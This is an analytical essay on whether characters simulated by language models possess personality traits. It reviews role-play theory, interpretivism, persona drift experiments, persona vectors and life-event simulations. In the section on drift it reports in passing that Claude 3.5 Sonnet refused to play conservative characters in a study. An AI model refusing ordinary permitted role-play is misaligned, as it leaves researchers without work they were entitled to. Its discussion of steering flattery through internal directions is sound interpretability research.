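Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that models play characters with traits but have none themselves. A language model predicts how a text will continue. If the text so far describes a person, the most likely continuation is something that person might say, so the model plays the part. Psychological words are useful for describing the part, but the system that produces it has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". A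 model that someone has coaxed into making threats is playing another character, and has no true self for the prompt to expose.

They also argue that the model often isn't simulating one fixed character. Suppose you ask a chatbot to think of an object and then try to guess it with yes-or-no questions. The chatbot gives each answer to fit the earlier ones, without having picked an object. If you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. By the same argument, after a model has read three facts about an accountant, it is still open whether he is shy. Each answer rules out some possible accountants and leaves a range of others. On this view, the questionnaire helped to create his score of 2.

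This argument is about base models, before the training that turns them into assistants. GPT-4o, which has had that training, often gave the same answer every time it replayed a persona. If a chatbot named the same object on every attempt at the guessing game, we couldn't tell whether it had chosen that object in advance or whether the object was just the most likely answer each time. So consistent answers across repeated runs weaken the evidence for the role-play view, but they can't refute it.

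Shanahan and colleagues also admit that the line between acting and role-playing an action begins to look "a little moot" once a model can send emails. A colleague who receives an insulting email has been insulted, even if the model was playing a role. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), a later paper by Shanahan, suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between role play and real behaviour. A simulated accountant in a questionnaire study has neither. Dung and Thormann (2026) propose empirical criteria for testing role-play explanations of deception by AI, and role-play explanations of traits need similar criteria.

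### Characters as real patterns

According to interpretivism, a system has a belief or desire if attributing that state to it makes good sense of its behaviour. This is close to Ryle's view of traits. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more cautious version, which attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to the systems we talk to. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition that a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. This leaves open whether the system really believes it.

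By extension, a simulated accountant that reliably behaves like an introvert is quasi-introverted. This is a weak claim, because Chalmers thinks it takes little to have a quasi-belief. He allows that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

Chalmers attributes states such as quasi-beliefs to a thread, a series of processing steps that each inherit the conversation so far, rather than to the model or any one machine. Congdon objects that a single instruction can turn a helpful assistant into a villain and invert its quasi-beliefs at once, which looks more like prediction from context than like psychology. A defender could reply that the villain is a new subject, but then the old subject's traits lasted only until someone gave that instruction.

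*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes further than Chalmers. It defends attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to models as long as we understand these states in undemanding terms, but recommends more caution about consciousness. That caution matters more for some traits than others. Conscientiousness is largely about what someone does, whereas neuroticism is a tendency to feel worried or upset, so a model that felt nothing could be neurotic only in a reduced sense, however anxious its answers sounded.

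Behaviour also has to be stable enough to interpret. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats this as the crucial question, and finds that models' behaviour in games suggests but does not establish that they have real plans.

Keeling and Street (2026) make the boldest claim. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, they argue that it is at least plausible that the characters in chatbot conversations have minds, though they leave open whether these minds are conscious. They borrow Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which lets us describe and predict something far more briefly than by listing every physical detail.

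Their contrast case is Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If two castaways separately tried to predict Wilson's moods, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball never does anything that could prove either of them wrong. By contrast, two users who disagree about whether a chatbot character will refuse a request can test their predictions by making the request.

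However, another of Keeling and Street's examples counts against the accountant's traits being real. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Attributing a temper to the Queen helps the other player predict what she will say next. Keeling and Street still deny that the Queen has a mind, because Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the Queen predict the same behaviour, and also explain what happens when Roberta steps out of character, which the Queen's temper can't.

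Keeling and Street think chatbots differ because there is no mind behind the character, playing it. That might be true of a model's default character, the Assistant. But when someone tells the Assistant to answer as an accountant, an existing character takes on another, much as Roberta does. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was playing an engineer when the researchers asked whether it was a language model. It replied that it was both a language model and an engineer. The simplest explanation is that there was only one character, an assistant playing an engineer. If so, Keeling and Street's reasoning implies that the accountant has no mind of his own and that his introversion is part of the Assistant's performance.

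The blog post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* also distinguishes the Assistant from other roles, using the example of a model that plays John F. Kennedy. The simulated Kennedy can't phone his wife or sign a cheque as the real one could, yet he understands nearly every common programming language. The model's circumstances repeatedly conflict with this role but fit the Assistant, who expects users and coding tools. A model that learns from its circumstances should therefore come to describe itself as something like the Assistant, rather than as Kennedy or a middle-aged accountant.

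*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* responds to a debate between Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of models at Anthropic. Lindsey argues that it is an empirical question whether training makes the Assistant different in kind from a character the model plays, such as Kennedy, and that much of the evidence suggests it doesn't. The post argues that the current experiments are unpersuasive, because a man who came to believe he was Jesus would probably go on using much the same brain representations as before.

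### From simulating a trait to possessing one

Bai and colleagues try to stay out of this debate. They warn that arguing over whether models have "real personality" risks "metaphysical speculation", and they assume that models have no mind of their own. But they conclude from their repeated questionnaires that the model can simulate human personality, "or can be said to possess personality traits", or exhibits personality when it plays a role.

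Simulating a personality is different from possessing one, and the experiments show only that models can do the first. A spreadsheet could store one answer sheet for each of five profiles and add a little random noise each time it gave answers. Its results would be stable, and a clustering algorithm would separate the profiles almost perfectly, but nobody would say the spreadsheet had five personalities. If "possess" means only that a system gives distinct scores to distinct profiles, the spreadsheet possesses personalities too, and the conclusion only restates the data. If it means more than that, Bai and colleagues need further evidence.

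Another argument is that the results show the model has absorbed knowledge of how people behave. Even if it has, a model can know a trait well without having it.

It is also odd that Bai and colleagues credit the model with the simulated traits, since the same model played all five characters and dropped each personality as soon as the prompt changed. When the prompt described nobody, the model showed a steady default, low in neuroticism. That default is the best candidate for a trait of the model's own, but Bai and colleagues call it a "systematic bias" and hope that richer profiles will suppress it.

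They also suggest that doubts about real personality undermine the premise of the Turing test. But a judge in a Turing test can ask anything, while the questionnaire has 120 fixed statements. Passing the test would also show only that the system could be mistaken for a human, not that it has any particular trait.

One could still make the weaker claim that a model given a certain profile tends to answer a personality questionnaire as a certain kind of person might. To count as an ordinary trait, this tendency would have to extend beyond questionnaire answers.

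| Test | Why a trait should pass it | Who could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability over time and across situations | A trait is a lasting tendency | Doris could accept a trait tied to one kind of situation |
| Effects on unprompted behaviour | A disposition covers far more than questionnaires | Nobody |
| Resistance to a changed prompt | An introvert who acts outgoing for a day is still an introvert | Anyone who counts the prompt as part of the character |
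| An identifiable internal cause | For Allport, the trait produces the behaviour | Ryle and most interpretivists |
| Lawful change with experience | People's traits shift with age and events | Ryle, since brittle glass can stay equally brittle |

### Drifting out of character

The clearest evidence of characters changing in mid-conversation concerns political views, not the Big Five. Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026), in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, put two copies of a model in a chatroom and told both to hold the same strong opinion, liberal or conservative, on a topic such as healthcare or gun control. The two exchanged 20 messages. They agreed from the start, so neither had any reason to change its mind. The researchers ran 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and political side, with nine models and eight topics. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused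 to play conservatives.)

Conservative characters often started arguing for the liberal side, sometimes within a few messages. The reverse was much rarer. When Mixtral discussed climate change, at least one conservative switched in 92% of conversations, and no liberal did. Telling the characters that they were very protective of their view made no difference. Their instructions also stayed within the model's context window, since even the longest conversation filled only 64% of it.

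A questionnaire missed most of this. When the researchers asked the same characters to rate a typical statement, most models answered as instructed.

Two features of the method exaggerate the drift. Coppolillo and colleagues counted the largest shift in each conversation but averaged the questionnaire answers over ten attempts. They also rewrote a character's instructions to match its new opinion once a message had shifted, which made a return to the old opinion less likely. But the model that judged the messages may have missed some drift. A second judge agreed about Mixtral's conservatives (93%) but also found drift in 30% of the liberal conversations. None of this explains why the first shift happened so often and mostly in one direction.

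The characters drifted towards the liberal views that many models express by default, perhaps because the model's own tendencies persisted. This matters for deciding whether a trait belongs to the character or the model. A simulated accountant's extraversion may drift even more, because his prompt doesn't mention it. The 300 runs in the study by Bai and colleagues tested whether the model creates the same man repeatedly. Each run started afresh, so they can't show whether he stays the same.

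It is also unclear whether a simulated person persists long enough to have stable traits. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an online post, discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that a chatbot character doesn't correspond to any persisting entity, partly because different machines may handle successive steps of one conversation. Keeling and Street reply that the continuity lies in the conversation. Similarly, in *The Princess Bride*, several men in turn become the Dread Pirate Roberts, and the character continues because each successor preserves enough of him.

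The questionnaire studies may not meet even this generous standard. Bai and colleagues split the 120 statements into six requests, and they don't mention including earlier answers in later requests. If they didn't, the simulated accountant who rated the second twenty statements had the same profile as the one who rated the first twenty, but no access to the earlier answers.

### Behaviour that nobody prompted

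The earlier comparisons of self-report and behaviour showed that traits stated in a prompt affect what models do only inconsistently. *Do AI Personas Grow?* adds a test in which the personality changes during the experiment. Its characters filled in the Big Five Inventory and made ten decisions in everyday scenarios, then went through an event such as a divorce or promotion and repeated both tasks. If the questionnaire measured something that guides behaviour, decisions should have changed when trait scores did.

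The models' choices barely changed along with their trait scores. The correlation between the two changes ranged from 0.003 to 0.105 across eight models, and was clearly above zero in only three. Changes are harder to measure than levels, so Mischel's 0.30 isn't a fair benchmark, and the study gives no human figure for comparison. But if a man's extraversion score falls while his choices stay the same, it isn't clear that he has become less outgoing.

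Researchers could test the simulated accountant without mentioning personality. They could have him plan a free weekend, answer an invitation, or deal with a colleague who has taken credit for his work. Judges who hadn't seen his profile could rate how outgoing he seemed, and researchers could compare those ratings with ratings of the default character in the same scenes.

If the simulated accountant is quiet only in scenes about the office, the model is probably following a stereotype about accountants. If his quietness is a trait in Allport's sense, it should also appear in scenes where nobody has mentioned accounting, such as his daughter's football match.

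### Changing the prompt

A real trait should persist when the prompt changes but the person it describes does not. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, two independent wordings of a life event moved the average trait score in the same direction for 80–93% of event and trait combinations, depending on the model. After three exchanges on unrelated subjects, 63–85% of the characters' clear shifts were still in the same direction. This is some evidence of persistence, but three exchanges take a few minutes, and the original description of the character stayed in the prompt.

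A harder test is whether the trait returns after an instruction to behave differently. An introvert can be sociable at a conference for a day and go home exhausted. Researchers could tell a simulated accountant who had been quiet to act outgoing for one scene, then withdraw the instruction and see whether he becomes quiet again. A sparse profile such as "45-year-old male accountant" suits this test because it doesn't mention the trait. If the prompt described him as quiet, the model could make him quiet again just by following the prompt.

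One could reasonably compare replacing a character's whole profile to brain surgery, which can change a person's personality without showing that they never had one. The comparison is much weaker for small changes to the prompt. The model had only three facts about the character, so deleting the word "accountant" may produce a different personality, whereas a real accountant doesn't stop being an introvert when he loses his job.

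If we accept the objection and treat the prompt as part of what has the trait, then the trait belongs to the model and prompt together, not to the model alone.

### Looking for an internal cause

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, looked for traits inside language models. A model's internal activity at each step of producing text is a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the average activity when the model displayed a trait, such as flattering the user, with the average when it didn't. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. Adding it while the model writes makes the model flatter the user more, and subtracting it makes the model do so less. This is better evidence of a cause than a factor analysis, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed as a result.

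*The Assistant Axis* applies the idea to a whole character, using a direction that runs towards or away from the default Assistant. Llama readily adopted human roles when it wasn't pushed in either direction. When the researchers pushed it away from the Assistant, it was more likely to deny being a language model, but it took on human roles less often and became a mystical figure instead. If a human role were a separate personality hidden behind the Assistant, weakening the Assistant should have strengthened that role. The result fits better with the idea that the Assistant plays the human roles.

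Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that a model simulates the Assistant as a character, and that this character's traits largely determine how AI assistants behave. If any simulated character has traits that cause behavior, the Assistant is the most likely one.

Finding an internal direction for a trait still doesn't prove that the simulated person has it. A model has to represent flattery to write about a courtier or read a flattering message, just as a novelist has to represent cruelty to write a cruel character. For the simulated accountant to be introverted himself, the direction would have to affect how he behaves and respond differently when he only describes a shy colleague. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods which match internal directions to beliefs or intentions are too fragile, and that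 interpretation should start from behaviour. On their view, a direction could support the behavioural tests but not replace them.

None of these experiments used a profile with only age, gender and occupation. A suitable experiment would first find a direction for extraversion in the model's activity, then check whether replacing "accountant" with "actor" in the profile moves the activity along it. Researchers could then cancel that movement and see whether the two characters still differed, both on the questionnaire and in conversation. If this removed the difference only on the questionnaire, the direction would explain the characters' different ratings but not their different behaviour in conversation.

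### Changing as people do

People's traits are lasting but not fixed. Psychologists have found, for example, that conscientiousness tends to rise when people start work and fall after they retire. *Do AI Personas Grow?* tested whether simulated people change in the same ways. Eleven models each played the 100 characters through eleven life events. In character, the model filled in the questionnaire, read about the event, wrote a first-person reflection on it, and filled in the questionnaire again.

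The characters' scores changed more after the events than when the characters simply retook the questionnaire, so the events had some effect. But changes were hardly more common for combinations of event and trait where research on people predicts a change (typically 44–84% of characters, depending on the model) than for those where it predicts no clear change (42–82%).

The models weren't much better at getting the direction of change right. Depending on the model, the main direction was right for 48–70% of the 27 combinations with a clear prediction, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The models did best on starting work and promotion, and all of them failed on retirement. Real retirees tend to become less conscientious, but in the median model, only 11.5% of the characters whose conscientiousness changed did so. The models may be repeating a general story in which big events help people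 to grow.

The study also reports that only 11–16% of individual changes were the right size. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the target range of 0.035 to 0.14 points comes from average changes in groups, and individuals vary far more than averages do. In the study by Park and colleagues, which used the same questionnaire, scores two weeks apart correlated at 0.86. If trait scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the differences between two such tests have a standard deviation of about 0.37, even without any life event. If those differences follow a bell curve, only about 11% of real people would land in the target range too.

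The same calculation also supports the study's finding that the characters reacted too much alike. The standard deviation of their changes was typically 0.19, about half of what ordinary retesting produces in people. Gender and world region made almost no difference to how they reacted. Real divorces leave some people devastated and others relieved, but the characters responded to divorce in much the same way.

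These characters had detailed descriptions of their behaviour, and the changes came within minutes, not years. The accountant is worse off, because nothing in his profile records what has happened to him. To simulate him at 65, a researcher could change the age and write "retired" after the occupation. The model would then answer as a typical retired accountant of 65, and nothing in the new prompt would connect him to the 45-year-old.
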